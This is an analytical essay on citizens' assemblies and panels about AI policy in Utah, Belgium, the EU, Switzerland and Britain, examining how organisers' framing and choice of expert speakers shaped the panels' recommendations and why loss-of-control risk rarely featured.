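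A smaller pilot assembly in Utah, which Mormon Women for Ethical Government helped to plan, had a wider subject. In September 2026, 40 residents spent two days on AI policy, which the planners chose because people had not yet split along party lines over AI. KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026) reports ten recommendations: three on education, three on how leaders should engage with the public, two on accountability and two on oversight. One of them, for a public information hub with a calendar of votes and meetings, had 95% support. One participant objected to how fast things were moving and did not want to feel caught up in a "race against China", but none of the four categories was about the pace of AI development.

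## How organisers framed AI for European citizens' panels

The organisers in Snohomish County and Utah shaped their assemblies by deciding what to ask. Organisers can also influence the answers by how they present the same question, which is called framing. Framing emphasises some aspects of an issue and obscures others, so that certain answers seem natural.

Framing affects what panel members think of, even when agenda setting does not limit what they may discuss. Suppose two panels are asked "How should Europe govern AI?" and may discuss anything they like. One hears first from an economist on competition with the United States and China, the other from a doctor whose diagnostic software missed tumours. The first panel will probably spend more time on investment and the second more on inspections. Someone comparing their recommendations could mistake this for a difference in what the public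 wants.

The two overlap in the wording of the question, as they did in Snohomish County, where the remit made it awkward to answer "not at all".

### Can discussion cancel a frame?

Members of a mini-public have time, hear several experts and talk to people unlike themselves, which ought to protect them from being swayed by how an issue is framed. An experiment published in 2003 by the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson partly supports this. Participants read about campaign finance reform, presented as a matter of either free speech or curbing special interests, and the two versions pushed their opinions apart. Conversation removed this effect only when it brought together people who had read different versions.

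Members of a citizens' panel arrive with different beliefs and can challenge them in discussion. But they all receive the same briefing and hear the same speakers, so if the organisers' account is one-sided, there may be nobody on the panel who knows the other side's arguments.

In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) examined a jury in Brussels that they had helped to design. About 20 residents considered an imaginary AI system that would decide who gets electricity during a partial power failure. They ranked types of household and set values and conditions for the system, with help from speculative fiction and AI-generated images. Pop Stefanija and Heyman concluded that the format gave weight to the experience of people without expertise but limited how jurors could frame the problem. The scenario assumed that there would be a shortage and that software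 would decide who got power. Jurors could set red lines for the system, but the most obvious response was to list conditions for improving it.

This self-criticism is credible, since organisers have more reason to praise their own jury than to criticise it. It does not show how much the frame mattered, because no second jury was given a different scenario. The panels in Belgium, at the European Commission and in Switzerland also had one group each. The evidence about framing there comes from comparing what organisers told participants with what participants wrote.

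### The Belgian panel

Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024, just after negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Its foreign ministry used the occasion to convene 60 Belgians for three weekends between February and April. Two Belgian firms ran the panel with Missions Publiques, a citizen-participation consultancy. According to the presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers posted 16,200 invitations, received 1,170 acceptances and deliberately drew extra young people, so 23 of the 60 members were aged 16 to 24. Each member received 320 euros, and only three dropped out.

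The organisers asked panel members how they viewed the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought to society, and what European political and private players should concentrate on over the next five years.

The organisers tried to avoid framing AI. They gave no opening lecture on what AI is and what challenges it poses, because they believed one would set a "framework" for everything that followed. Members instead watched demonstrations of 15 applications, in fields from health to defence, and said what they thought and felt. The themes for later discussion came from these conversations. The organisers also left out explanations of how AI works, because they saw citizens' expertise as social and human.

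Even without the lecture, demonstrations of working products framed AI for the panel. They presented it as a set of tools, each with a purpose and an operator, and could not show a system that might escape human control in 20 years. The five-year horizon in the third question also favoured problems that were already visible.

Two researchers who attended all three weekends, Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, add that members received a list of books, films and television series. It included *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Blade Runner 2049* and *Black Mirror*, along with books by the president of Microsoft and by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division. Dangerous machines therefore appeared in the fiction, and useful ones in the demonstrations. (Suleyman's book, *The Coming Wave*, is in large part a warning that AI will be hard to contain, but how many members read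 it is unknown.)

The panel produced nine key messages, each with observations and ideas to explore.

| Message | Examples of what members wanted |
|---|---|
| Work | AI that helps people without replacing them, and retraining, perhaps paid for by a robot tax |
| Learning to deal with AI | Critical use taught in schools, and minimum ages for some applications |
| Economic system and power | Study of a universal basic income, and several European AI companies instead of one champion |
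| Research | More money for universities, and AI applied to medicine and nuclear fusion |
| Environment | An eco-label, and financial penalties for uses that fail an assessment |
| Deepfakes | Classification as high-risk under the AI Act |
| The EU in the world | More investment, and training data that the EU can inspect |
| Global agreements | Rules on ethics (including armed conflict), climate and social justice |
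| Human in the loop | People involved throughout a decision, and not only at the end |

None of the nine messages concerns AI that escapes human control. The closest the panel came was a poem in its introduction, by a member called Jonny, that compares AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom. Members also cited treaties on nuclear weapons and landmines as models for global agreements on AI. They were fairly relaxed about weapons. They wanted people to bear ultimate responsibility, but could accept a machine's decision if people controlled the data behind it, and they thought an unemotional machine might even choose to stay out of a conflict.

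The panel did look far ahead on other subjects. Members worried that if AI did most of the work, taxes on wages would no longer pay for social security. They admitted that they had not reached a developed view on this and asked for a separate panel. They were more confident about distant benefits, and wrote that AI might help make nuclear fusion work, providing almost unlimited clean energy. Fusion power is as speculative as many of the dangers that experts debate, so members were evidently willing to speculate. They had seen and heard much more about what AI might achieve than about how it might go badly wrong.

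Members filled in the same questionnaire at the start and the end, scoring each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to the employment sector | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |

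The Belgian Presidency attributes the shift to the power of citizens' panels to transform opinions, although it warns against generalising from 60 people. There was no control group. The result on employment is odd, because members rated it 1.5 on average but also approved a text warning of rising unemployment, lost pay and threatened professions. They may have come to think that good policy could prevent these harms. If so, the questionnaire measured their optimism about the response to the dangers described in the written messages.

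### Imagining 2050 at the European Commission

A year earlier, the European Commission had convened a panel on virtual worlds, or metaverses, which are computer-generated environments that people enter as avatars. AI was a minor theme, though one recommendation was that it should support the police in these worlds. The panel is a useful comparison because Missions Publiques also helped organise it and the technology's future was just as uncertain.

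The Commission invited 150 people from all 27 member states, a third of them under 26, and 140 attended at least one of three weekends between February and April 2023. The second weekend took place in a virtual world. Missions Publiques' *Here’s what happened when 150 citizens deliberated on and in the Metaverse* describes a crowd of avatars in front of a copy of the Commission's premises. Participants were therefore judging the technology while experiencing one of its more attractive uses.

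Unlike the Belgians, these participants had a briefing document, the European Commission's *European Citizens Panel virtual worlds* (2023). It forecasts that the market will grow from about 36 billion euros in 2021 to almost 900 billion by 2030, and mentions up to 800,000 new jobs in Europe by 2025. It lists the benefits first, starting with trying on clothes before ordering them online, and then gives a long and alarming list of pitfalls, including sexual assault, the manipulation of elections, addiction and the abuse of power by a few technology giants. The document is balanced in the number of topics it covers, but it attaches large figures to the economic benefits and none to the harms, which makes the harms seem more speculative than the benefits.

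On the second day, before most of the expert presentations, the organisers asked 12 groups to imagine European virtual worlds in 2050. Each group made two collages from cut-up magazines, one of a utopia and one of a dystopia. By then, participants had received the kit, heard a short introduction from a Commission official, toured an exhibition and spent a morning comparing experiences. The next day, experts answered participants' questions, and comedians improvised replies to the same questions. Speakers on the economy, security, health and democracy came two weeks later.

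Petit and Oleart observe that these visions became the basis for the final recommendations, although participants did not yet know enough to connect them to reality. The European Commission's *European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023) partly supports this, as experts used the results of the first weekend to choose the four themes for the second. At the last working session, two months after the collages, one participant was still asking what the metaverse was.

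An exercise like this is a reasonable way to find out what people value. A collage of lonely figures in headsets shows that its makers care about human contact, but not whether such a future is likely. Participants had no basis for judging that, since, according to the kit, nobody yet had a clear picture of what metaverses would become. Asking for one utopia and one dystopia also leaves out gradual or mixed outcomes. If a panel on AI did the same, a collage might show killer robots next to an empty job centre, with nothing to indicate that the evidence for one is far better than for the other.

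### The charge of citizenwashing

Petit and Oleart accuse both panels of "citizenwashing", in which an authority creates the illusion of acting for the public without seriously intending to use the public's input. They argue that the panels lent democratic legitimacy to existing EU policy that large technology companies had influenced. They also cite Lafont's separate objection that mini-publics demand blind deference from everyone else. They observed every plenary and as many working groups as they could, but in Belgium they could follow only the French-speaking groups. Their case rests on four claims about what happened, some much better supported than others.

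The claim that organisers treated the technology as inevitable is largely right. The Commission asked for principles and actions to guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", and the Belgian organisers asked questions that assumed the "further evolution" of AI. This is agenda setting as much as framing. The Belgian organisers say in their defence that members themselves decided which direction the panel took. Members did propose limits on particular uses, such as penalties to deter suppliers from launching useless applications, and a power to force companies to withdraw systems that break European rules. But they did not ask anyone to slow the development of AI as a whole. They wrote in their introduction, "The genie is out of the bottle, a world without AI is gone". They may have picked up this view from the organisers or already held it when they arrived, as many people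 do.

Petit and Oleart also report that the Belgian organisers stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China. The Commission's kit has a milder version, in which companies in North America and Asia are at the cutting edge and the EU "needs to steer", but Europe is already a strong contender in some kinds of software. The leading AI companies are in fact mostly American or Chinese, but an accurate frame can still direct members' attention. The Belgian members wrote that Europe had a competitive disadvantage and that catching up might cost several hundred billion euros.

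But the members accepted only part of the argument. They doubted that Europe could win a global race, and gave this as a reason to pursue international agreements, where it could promote its own values. They also worried that such agreements might slow Europe down and benefit other powers. Proposals to pause AI development meet the same objection, and members who see AI mainly as a race will find it persuasive.

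The most serious criticism concerns the choice of speakers. According to Petit and Oleart, the experts in Belgium mostly described AI positively, except when discussing deepfakes, and critics from trade unions and digital rights groups were missing. The Belgian report lists 35 guest speakers and advisers from universities, hospitals, public agencies, consultancies and technology companies. None of the affiliations given is a union or a digital rights group. Two of the 35 worked for Microsoft, and a third Microsoft employee sat on the seven-member oversight committee. The organisers reply that they involved many stakeholders so that members could hear different viewpoints, but the range of speakers was narrower than their number suggests.

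Petit and Oleart add that members were highly critical of AI in the early sessions, and that the organisers changed the choice of experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" this. They also saw a moderator cut off a member who asked why the session on defence mentioned the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in Gaza. If organisers respond to criticism by bringing in more favourable speakers, the rise in trust from 2.6 to 3.8 is hard to interpret, because members answered the second questionnaire after hearing those speakers. The experts were more critical on deepfakes, which may be partly why one of the panel's most urgent messages was about them. But deepfakes were in the news and easy to understand, so members might have reached the same view without those experts.

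The claim is weaker for the panel on virtual worlds. A manager from the carmaker Renault spoke, and the organisers played a three-minute company film about its industrial metaverse without a critical view alongside it. But the European Commission's list of speakers also includes a member of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, a campaigner from the European Citizen Action Service and a researcher from the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch body that studies how technology affects society.

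The remaining claim is that the recommendations ended up close to existing policy. Of the 23 recommendations on virtual worlds, Petit and Oleart count only one that mentions binding legislation and one that mentions penalties for companies. They undercount. Besides the recommendation they cite, which would oblige manufacturers to make repairable equipment, another calls for new regulations and a mandatory way for users to consent to data collection. A third would bar countries that do not respect EU labour law from providing metaverse services in the European market, a drastic trade measure that is nothing like existing policy.

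The Belgian messages also depart from official policy in places. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024) itself notes "some distance" between citizens' concerns and the AI Act, above all on deepfakes and the environment. The distance is somewhat smaller than this press release suggests. The release says the act does not mention AI's environmental impact, but the act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption. Still, an organiser that only wanted praise for the new law would probably not have publicised members' surprise that it treats deepfakes as low-risk. Petit and Oleart's statement that the visions paid little attention to environmental implications is difficult to reconcile with the panel's decision to devote one of its nine messages to them.

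Petit and Oleart's case is stronger when applied to the Commission's choice of recommendations. The German website Bürgerrat, in *Virtual worlds for everyone*, describes the policy that the Commission adopted in July 2023 as "largely inspired" by the panel's 23 recommendations. The Commission annexed a citizens' report to the policy and later published a public guide, *Virtual Worlds Toolbox*, in response to the panel. Yet by the Commission's own account, its new actions addressed five of the recommendations, and work on a sixth, on digital identity, was already in progress. The five concern financial support, forums for cooperation, teacher training, health research and a strong role for the EU. They do not include the mandatory consent system or the restriction on market access. Participants had given all 23 recommendations very similar levels of support, so the selection did not follow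 from their votes.

The Commission explains that it took account of the EU's legal powers and available resources, which is a legitimate reason to leave out an international police force for the metaverse. But as a result, recommendations close to the Commission's plans received a citizens' endorsement, while the more demanding ones stayed in the annex. "Citizenwashing" is too strong a word, because the Commission published everything and acted on some of it. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Assessing the European Citizens’ Panels* (2023) judged the Commission's first three panels more moderately, finding "huge potential" in the format and calling for greater ambition.

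### The Swiss assembly

If EU policy explains these results, a panel outside the EU should turn out differently. In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that runs assemblies chosen by lot, designed the process. No government commissioned the assembly, and its organisers had no law to defend.

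According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers sent a questionnaire to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland and received 734 replies. Of those respondents, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and the organisers selected 40 of them by weighted lottery. The organisers acknowledge that the low response rate probably means people who felt unfamiliar with AI stayed away.

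The questionnaire asked directly about a speculative risk. Respondents said how concerned they were about six possible problems, and these are the shares who were very or extremely concerned:

| Problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as hacking | 81% |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% |
| Loss of privacy | 65% |
| AI that becomes too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% |
| Job losses | 59% |
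| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% |

Respondents also chose up to two priorities for Swiss policy. The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that 68% chose data protection, 41% chose ethics and transparency, and 40% chose the prevention of uncontrolled or dangerous AI. Protecting workers from unemployment came far behind, at about 17% if its published share of all responses converts to a share of respondents in the same way. "Uncontrolled or dangerous" is broad enough to include a faulty medical device. Even so, respondents put loss of control well ahead of job losses when they had to choose, and did not treat it as a remote concern to address after present harms.

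The assembly then set its own agenda. Members heard a factual introduction to AI, talked with two members of the Swiss parliament and questioned experts. They identified eight groups of issues and reduced them to five. For most of the five, they wrote two proposals for society and two for policymakers. The organisers count 20 proposals in all, including a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance.

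In their preamble, members asked for limits on the capacity of AI systems to make decisions on their own, and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". This is closer to the problem of losing control of AI than anything in the Belgian messages. One possible reason is that every member had been recruited through a questionnaire that listed uncontrollable AI as a problem, though by late 2025 the idea was also much more familiar from the news. But none of the 20 proposals sets out how to limit autonomous systems, so a concern that 40% of respondents had chosen as a priority appears in the assembly's work only as a general principle. Members had to write proposals that Swiss society or politicians could carry out, which is much easier for a label or a training course than for systems that foreign companies build.

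An assembly with no EU institution behind it also concentrated on education, jobs, labels and research funding, and its members also came to view AI more favourably. This makes it less likely that the EU panels produced such results mainly because officials wanted them. The shared format is a more likely cause, since each process moved from expert introductions to practical proposals for institutions.

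The Swiss organisers had their own interests. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, gave the introductory lecture, which covered open AI models and Swiss initiatives. The members later recommended lasting public funding for AI research, citing as examples EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped develop. They may have made this recommendation simply because they trusted universities, as 57% of survey respondents did, compared with 10% who trusted technology companies.

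In the exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. This is good evidence that nobody felt pushed, but weaker evidence that the topic was not framed, because participants can notice a one-sided speaker much more easily than a subject that never came up.

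## Who the experts were in the British panels

Petit and Oleart's complaint about the speakers in Belgium would matter less on many other subjects. If a citizens' jury is deciding on a bypass, the experts all agree that the road would carry traffic and cut through a wood, and the jurors' own experience of traffic helps them weigh the rest. Experts on AI disagree about whether some of the dangers are real. A panel that hears three researchers who expect AI to escape human control and one who finds the idea far-fetched will probably rank that danger higher than a panel with the opposite balance. Members can't check either side against their own experience, as they could with claims about fraudulent phone calls.

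Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, cite research in which the information given to participants influenced their opinions more than any other part of the process. They add that a mini-public is highly open to manipulation if its organisers handle witnesses badly. Kyi and colleagues cite research that seems to conflict with this, finding that framing by elites does not easily sway mini-publics. Both could be right, since members may resist a politician's framing and still depend on the witnesses for their facts.

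### Three ways to choose speakers

Organisers could invite speakers in proportion to expert opinion, so that if nine in ten specialists accept a finding, nine in ten speakers do too. On settled science, this stops a few dissenters from looking like half the field. For AI, organisers would first have to decide whose opinion to count. Polls of machine-learning engineers, employment lawyers and researchers on catastrophic risk would probably give three different proportions. A warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm is arguably an expert too. Lightbody and Roberts (2019), in *Experts*, list defining expertise among the difficulties.

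Counting the experts on each side also ignores how sure they are. If all 20 experts in one field put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, while in another field one expert is certain of catastrophe and 19 are certain it will never happen, the average estimate is 5% in both. But speakers drawn from the first field would all be somewhat worried, and nearly all those from the second would dismiss the danger. Roberts and colleagues report that organisers have experimented little with how mini-publics hear evidence, so the case for choosing speakers in proportion to expert opinion rests mostly on argument.

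Equal time for opposing sides is easier to arrange. Roberts and colleagues studied three juries, with 47 members in all, that met in Scottish towns in the autumn and winter of 2013/14 to discuss onshore wind farms. Each jury heard two witnesses in favour of wind farms, two against and one neutral witness who gave the background. The witnesses spoke for 10 to 15 minutes and then took questions for about 20. They answered the jurors' remaining questions by email before the juries met again two or three weeks later. The format suited the subject because people were either for or against building the turbines.

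The AI debate has more than two camps, so members can hear a lopsided majority on a question even when every camp gets equal time. For example, a panel might have six speakers: two who fear loss of control, two who campaign on present harms such as biased software, and two who think both fears are overdone. Members might hear two of them say that loss of control is a serious risk and four say that it isn't. The same six might split four to two in favour of stricter rules for companies now. Equal time can also promote a view that almost no specialist holds, simply because it is the opposite of another one.

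Members could instead choose the speakers themselves. Roberts and colleagues rank five arrangements, from least to most preferable:

1. The body that commissioned the process recommends the witnesses.
2. An oversight panel recommends them.
3. Members decide how to find and select them.
4. Members pick from a menu of people who have agreed to appear.
5. Members name the people they want.

Their reason is that experts or sponsors who choose the witnesses tend to reproduce the existing balance of power over what people discuss. But beginners may not know whom they need to hear, and may pick speakers who already agree with them. The Australian foundation newDemocracy teaches members about this confirmation bias as part of their training in critical thinking, according to its *Choosing Expert Speakers* (2017). Training does not help with a danger that members have never heard of, since nobody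 will ask for a speaker on it. Giving members a list to choose from would help, but the result would then depend partly on who wrote the list.

Roberts and colleagues describe another proposal, from the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, that citizens should decide the aims of a policy while experts work out the means and the consequences. They object that citizens rightly care about means too. The division is also difficult to apply to AI. Whether advanced systems might escape control is a question about consequences, so it would be left to the experts, who disagree about it.

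In both British exercises, the organisers chose the evidence. Only one of the exercises was a mini-public, with members recruited by lottery.

### The People's Panel on AI

The People's Panel on AI met in London during the week of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The campaign group Connected by Data organised the panel in six weeks. It had helped lead the open letter against the summit's focus on remote risks. Hopkins Van Mil, a social research firm, ran the discussions.

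Tim Davies, then Connected by Data's research director, wrote most of its bulletins on the panel, including *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (2023), which describes the recruitment. The Sortition Foundation, which runs lotteries for mini-publics, advertised the panel to people on its list of potential participants. More than 490 expressed an interest, and a stratified lottery picked 12 of them, aged 22 to 70, from different parts of England. The lottery also balanced people who felt confident explaining AI with people who had never thought about it. Eleven of the 12 finished.

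Eleven people is very few for a group that Connected by Data calls representative. If one person in ten held a particular fear, a random group of 11 would have a 31% chance of including nobody who held it. The list may also attract people who are unusually keen on public meetings.

The panel learned about AI at the AI Fringe, a series of public events that the advisory firm Milltown Partners ran alongside the government's summit. According to the AI Fringe report, the events were meant to expand the discussion beyond the summit's focus on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. About two dozen partners supported the events, including Google DeepMind, Accenture, Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society. None of the partners worked mainly on catastrophic risk from AI, although DeepMind employs researchers who do.

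| Day | What members did | Whom they heard |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October | Introductions, then talks at the British Library | Nick Clegg (Meta), Madhumita Murgia (*Financial Times*), the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, Chloe Smith MP, Abeba Birhane (Mozilla Foundation) |
| 1 November | Tried out ChatGPT, talked to scientists, attended a session on public voice | Researchers on AI in health, work, creativity and truth |
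| 2 November | Sessions on work and democracy, the summit's closing plenary on video, questions to a panel of their own | Katie Arthur (the government's technology department), Martin Tisné (Luminate), Jack Stilgoe (Responsible AI UK), Abigail Gilbert (Institute for the Future of Work) |
| 3 November | Wrote and presented recommendations | Responses from Google, Mozilla, techUK and others |

Shadbolt and Smith spoke in a panel discussion about the need for a conversation on AI safety, according to Davies's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (2023). Birhane then helped members reflect on the day. The Mozilla Foundation, where Birhane worked, was the People's Panel's main funder.

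The scientists' session took place in the Hopes and Fears Lab, a travelling installation where visitors talk to a researcher one to one. KCESP, the Cambridge centre that runs the lab, reports that several members called these talks a highlight of the week. ChatGPT also named Boris Johnson as prime minister, which showed members that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. Davies's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (2023) quotes a facilitator's summary that "understanding the limits seems to help us be more hopeful." That makes sense for a 2023 chatbot, but it does little to answer the argument about loss of control, which concerns systems without those limits.

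Connected by Data's advisory group included Lex Harrison of Milltown Partners, Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Richard Milne of KCESP. Milltown also ran the Fringe, KCESP supplied the lab and some of the money, and the Ada Lovelace Institute paid for the evaluation. These connections probably made it possible to set up the panel in six weeks, but they also meant that the advisers were partly judging their own organisations' contributions.

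### Speed and credibility

Connected by Data (2024) reports that Henrietta Hopkins, who led the facilitation, had never run a process so quickly and worried that it would not allow proper deliberation. Afterwards she thought it had, and that the intensity had helped members trust one another. Her view carries limited weight because she was judging her own work.

By the third evening, the members had spent only about six hours discussing AI, by the organisers' count, because much of the programme consisted of listening to other people's events. The panel also fell short of the OECD's four full days, since it began at lunchtime on the first day and spent the last afternoon on the presentation.

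An independent evaluator followed the week, collected feedback and helped the organisers adjust as they went. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) quotes the evaluator's comment that the project was "really pushing the boundaries of public deliberation", made the day before members wrote their recommendations. The evaluator also praised the "flexibility and adaptability" of the team and the members. Flexibility is useful when a panel has to follow someone else's conference programme, but it makes the process harder to repeat or check, since the evidence members hear depends on that week's events. An evaluator who gives advice during an event can prevent mistakes, but is less independent when judging the outcome.

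The panel had 11 members. In the AI Fringe report, the organisers wrote that no single group can speak for the entire public and that members did not agree on everything.

### What the panel recommended

The seven recommendations appear in Davies's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*. In shortened form, members asked for:

1. a global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the global south
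2. a British system of governance with citizens at its heart, in which round tables of specialists supply the evidence
3. a campaign to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes and workplaces, covering risks such as addiction to social media as well as opportunities
4. training to help people move into work alongside AI, perhaps from a fund that employers pay into
5. a continuing national conversation, with the People's Panel kept in being
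6. inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs
7. transparency from everyone involved, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that investigators could open after something goes wrong

The members also set red lines. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, lists them: AI should not increase inequality or division, profile people in ways that undermine equality, abuse personal data, or take over from humans where human contact is better, and judges and jurors should remain human.

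None of the recommendations or red lines mentions extinction or AI that escapes human control, and the daily bulletins record no discussion of either. Much of the list is about everyday life. Members mostly wanted enforcement from regulation, and one asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?"

But the panel was also concerned about catastrophic risks. On the last morning, members reviewed the Fringe and the summit and named the subjects they had wanted to hear more about. These included climate change, the power of technologists, current harms (especially through social media), and practical safety systems for AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. Although they had spent the week alongside a government summit on the dangers of advanced AI, they felt that nobody had told them how people would prevent this last danger.

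The flight recorder is the recommendation closest to a technical safety measure, and it shows how members applied ideas from familiar risks to AI. Aviation became safer partly because investigators could learn from each crash. A recorder would be just as valuable for an AI system that gives dangerous medical advice or breaks into a hospital's network. It would do little about a disaster that leaves nobody to investigate it, so a panel that had studied that possibility might also have asked for checks before release.

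### Did the Fringe tilt the result?

It is reasonable to suspect that it did. Connected by Data reports that the Fringe set out to discuss AI's effects on society now, "rather than purely existential harms". The group also made its own sympathies clear when it wrote that some members had begun with only uninformed "fears" about "robots taking over". In the Fringe's report, industry contributors accept that existential risks matter but argue that these risks "fall outside the general public's sphere of influence". That is a poor reason to leave them out of a public discussion, since citizens have no direct influence over nuclear weapons either but vote for the people who do.

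Members also had unequal access to the two sides of the argument. They could question people who worked on employment, responsible innovation and public participation, but they received the summit's conclusions on frontier AI as a video recording. One of the four experts on their own panel came from the department that hosted the summit, but none of the other three came from an organisation devoted to catastrophic risk. That session covered who should do what in AI governance, which is hard to decide well without some idea of how bad the worst outcome could be.

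But there is decent evidence that members brought most of their interest in everyday harms with them. On 25 October, before the Fringe began, they told the organisers on a video call that they were thinking about health care, social media, manipulated information, reliance on AI, and jobs. They also asked how safe AI was and whether it could get into the wrong hands. Most of these concerns remained at the end, though the worry about the wrong hands had grown into the one about weapons. The clearest additions were climate change and the power of technologists. The members' early interest in everyday harms fits what Hoes and Gilardi found among people who had not deliberated.

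The week could still have affected the outcome by leaving members' first impressions of loss of control unchanged. They had little prior view on the subject, and nobody gave them the materials to form one. A comparison panel that spent the same four days with the summit's loss-of-control roundtable might have reached quite different conclusions, or it might still have focused on jobs.

The case that the panel was tilted is stronger on public participation. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a powerful say over data and AI, organised the panel "to highlight the lack of public input", according to its *Annual Report 2023–24*. Members attended a Fringe session on public voice, and in three of their seven recommendations they asked for a role for citizens. In one they asked for the panel itself to continue. They may have reached this view because the week had gone well,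 but they had heard nobody argue that lay panels are a bad way to govern technology.

The organisers make a serious case for their design. Davies points out that the government held few, if any, direct discussions with members of the public in its consultation before the summit, yet reported that "public scepticism and fears" were holding back adoption. A summit gives a panel an audience and a date, and the panel costs little compared with the summit. For these reasons, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) calls for a similar review alongside every future summit.

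Davies also argues that everyday AI prepares people to think about frontier AI. In this view, people who have discussed who should control a smart speaker's recordings have worked out values that can guide rules for more advanced systems. This is right about values such as consent, openness and the ability to complain, but less convincing about risk. Someone can know how much privacy they would trade for convenience and not know how large a chance of catastrophe a company should be allowed to take, because the smart-speaker discussion involves no loss that society cannot undo.

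### The Edinburgh exchange

In March 2026 the University of Edinburgh held a one-day event called the Data and AI Exchange, which produced a call for a citizens' assembly on AI. The university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* distinguishes the event from such an assembly, describing it as a "stakeholder assembly" of people from government, the health service, finance, universities and civic groups, along with some members of the wider public. The Exchange was therefore not a mini-public, and its conclusions are evidence of what a well-connected cross-section of Scottish public life thinks about AI.

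The day had three sessions, on infrastructure, on adoption in public services and education, and on ethics and governance. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026), speakers opened each session, and the 99 participants then moved to 13 tables, each with a different open-ended prompt. People talked in pairs, then as a table, and each table wrote three policy actions on cards. Facilitators pinned the cards to a wall, grouped them and marked duplicates to show where agreement was strongest. Oliver Escobar, the professor of public policy who designed the event, summed up at the end.

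There was no vote. The University wrote the 16 recommendations itself, and states that the discussions "shaped" them and that they are not a verbatim record. This matters most where participants disagreed. The rules for companies that want health data are an example:

- Participants developed a "triple bottom line" test. A company would have to show a benefit to society and a contribution to scientific discovery as well as a commercial return.
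- Some participants doubted that companies should have access at all, and the session reached no conclusion on this.
- The published recommendation asks the Scottish Government for better "mechanisms and guidance for commercial access" that meet the test, which assumes that access will go ahead.
- The University's press release describes a call for a *statutory* public benefit requirement, a word that is missing from the recommendation.

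The report recommends that any new commercial data centre in Scotland should set up a community benefit trust, as wind and solar farms often do, so that the places that host them share in the gains. It also recommends publishing figures on water use, energy sources and carbon. Participants doubted that environmental concerns would change what governments or companies do, and saw publishing the figures as a condition for public support.

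The day's common theme was public benefit. The University describes the underlying question as "on whose terms, under whose oversight, and to whose benefit" AI should develop, and says the question was not whether to develop it. Other recommendations would divide medical AI into administrative, diagnostic and interventional uses, set standards to match the risk of each, and clarify who is responsible when an AI-informed decision harms a patient.

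### Speakers and themes in Edinburgh

The University lists 13 speakers, ten of them its own. The other three came from the national qualifications body, the city council and a climate institute in Edinburgh. The speakers' subjects predict the results well.

Participants in the ethics and governance session heard from Cathie Sudlow, a leader in population health; Deborah Fry, a child protection researcher; and Morgan Currie, a lecturer on data and society. According to the University, three themes then "emerged" from the table discussions: health data, children's online safety, and data analytics in public decisions. The speakers in the infrastructure session worked on energy-efficient hardware, supercomputing and multilingual language technology. That session's recommendations covered environmental reporting, the supercomputer, and co-funding European models that would represent Scottish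 and British culture.

The University also notes that health dominated the session on adoption. The agenda did not require this, and the University attributes it to the participants, who kept returning to the subject. Three of that session's seven speakers worked on medical informatics or surgery. Participants might well have raised health anyway, since many Scots depend on the health service and some of those present worked in it, but the speakers had made it the most familiar example.

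The convener's interests are visible too. Mark Parsons, who directs the centre that operates the national supercomputer, was one of the speakers, and the report asks the UK Government for long-term funding for that machine. In support, it cites an evaluation that credits the current supercomputer with £4.3 billion for the economy, on a project cost of about £105 million, and gives the return as £8.30 per pound. Those sums imply about £41 per pound, so the £8.30 must count costs that the report leaves out. The report also praises the University's own skills programme and recommends the University as "institutional partner" for the proposed citizens' assembly. EPFL's assembly had similarly recommended public money for research like EPFL's.

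The recommendations may still be right. A standing assembly is a sensible idea, and Edinburgh has expertise in running one. But a public body would want to know how speakers chosen differently would have ranked these requests against others.

None of the 16 recommendations mentions long-term danger. The foreword says the report leaves out some subjects and names national security as one that deserves separate attention. Timing explains a little of the omission, because most of the published incidents with AI agents came later in 2026. But the debate about loss of control was already years old, and none of the 13 speakers had a job title that suggested they would raise it.

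| | People's Panel on AI | Data and AI Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | Connected by Data, a campaign group | University of Edinburgh |
| Participants | 12 recruited, 11 finished | 99 |
| Selection | Lottery among volunteers on an opt-in list | People from different sectors, some from the wider public |
| Length | Four days | One day |
| Who chose the evidence | The Fringe's organisers, then Connected by Data and its partners | The University |
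| Frontier risk | A panel on AI safety and a recording of the summit's plenary | None in the published report |
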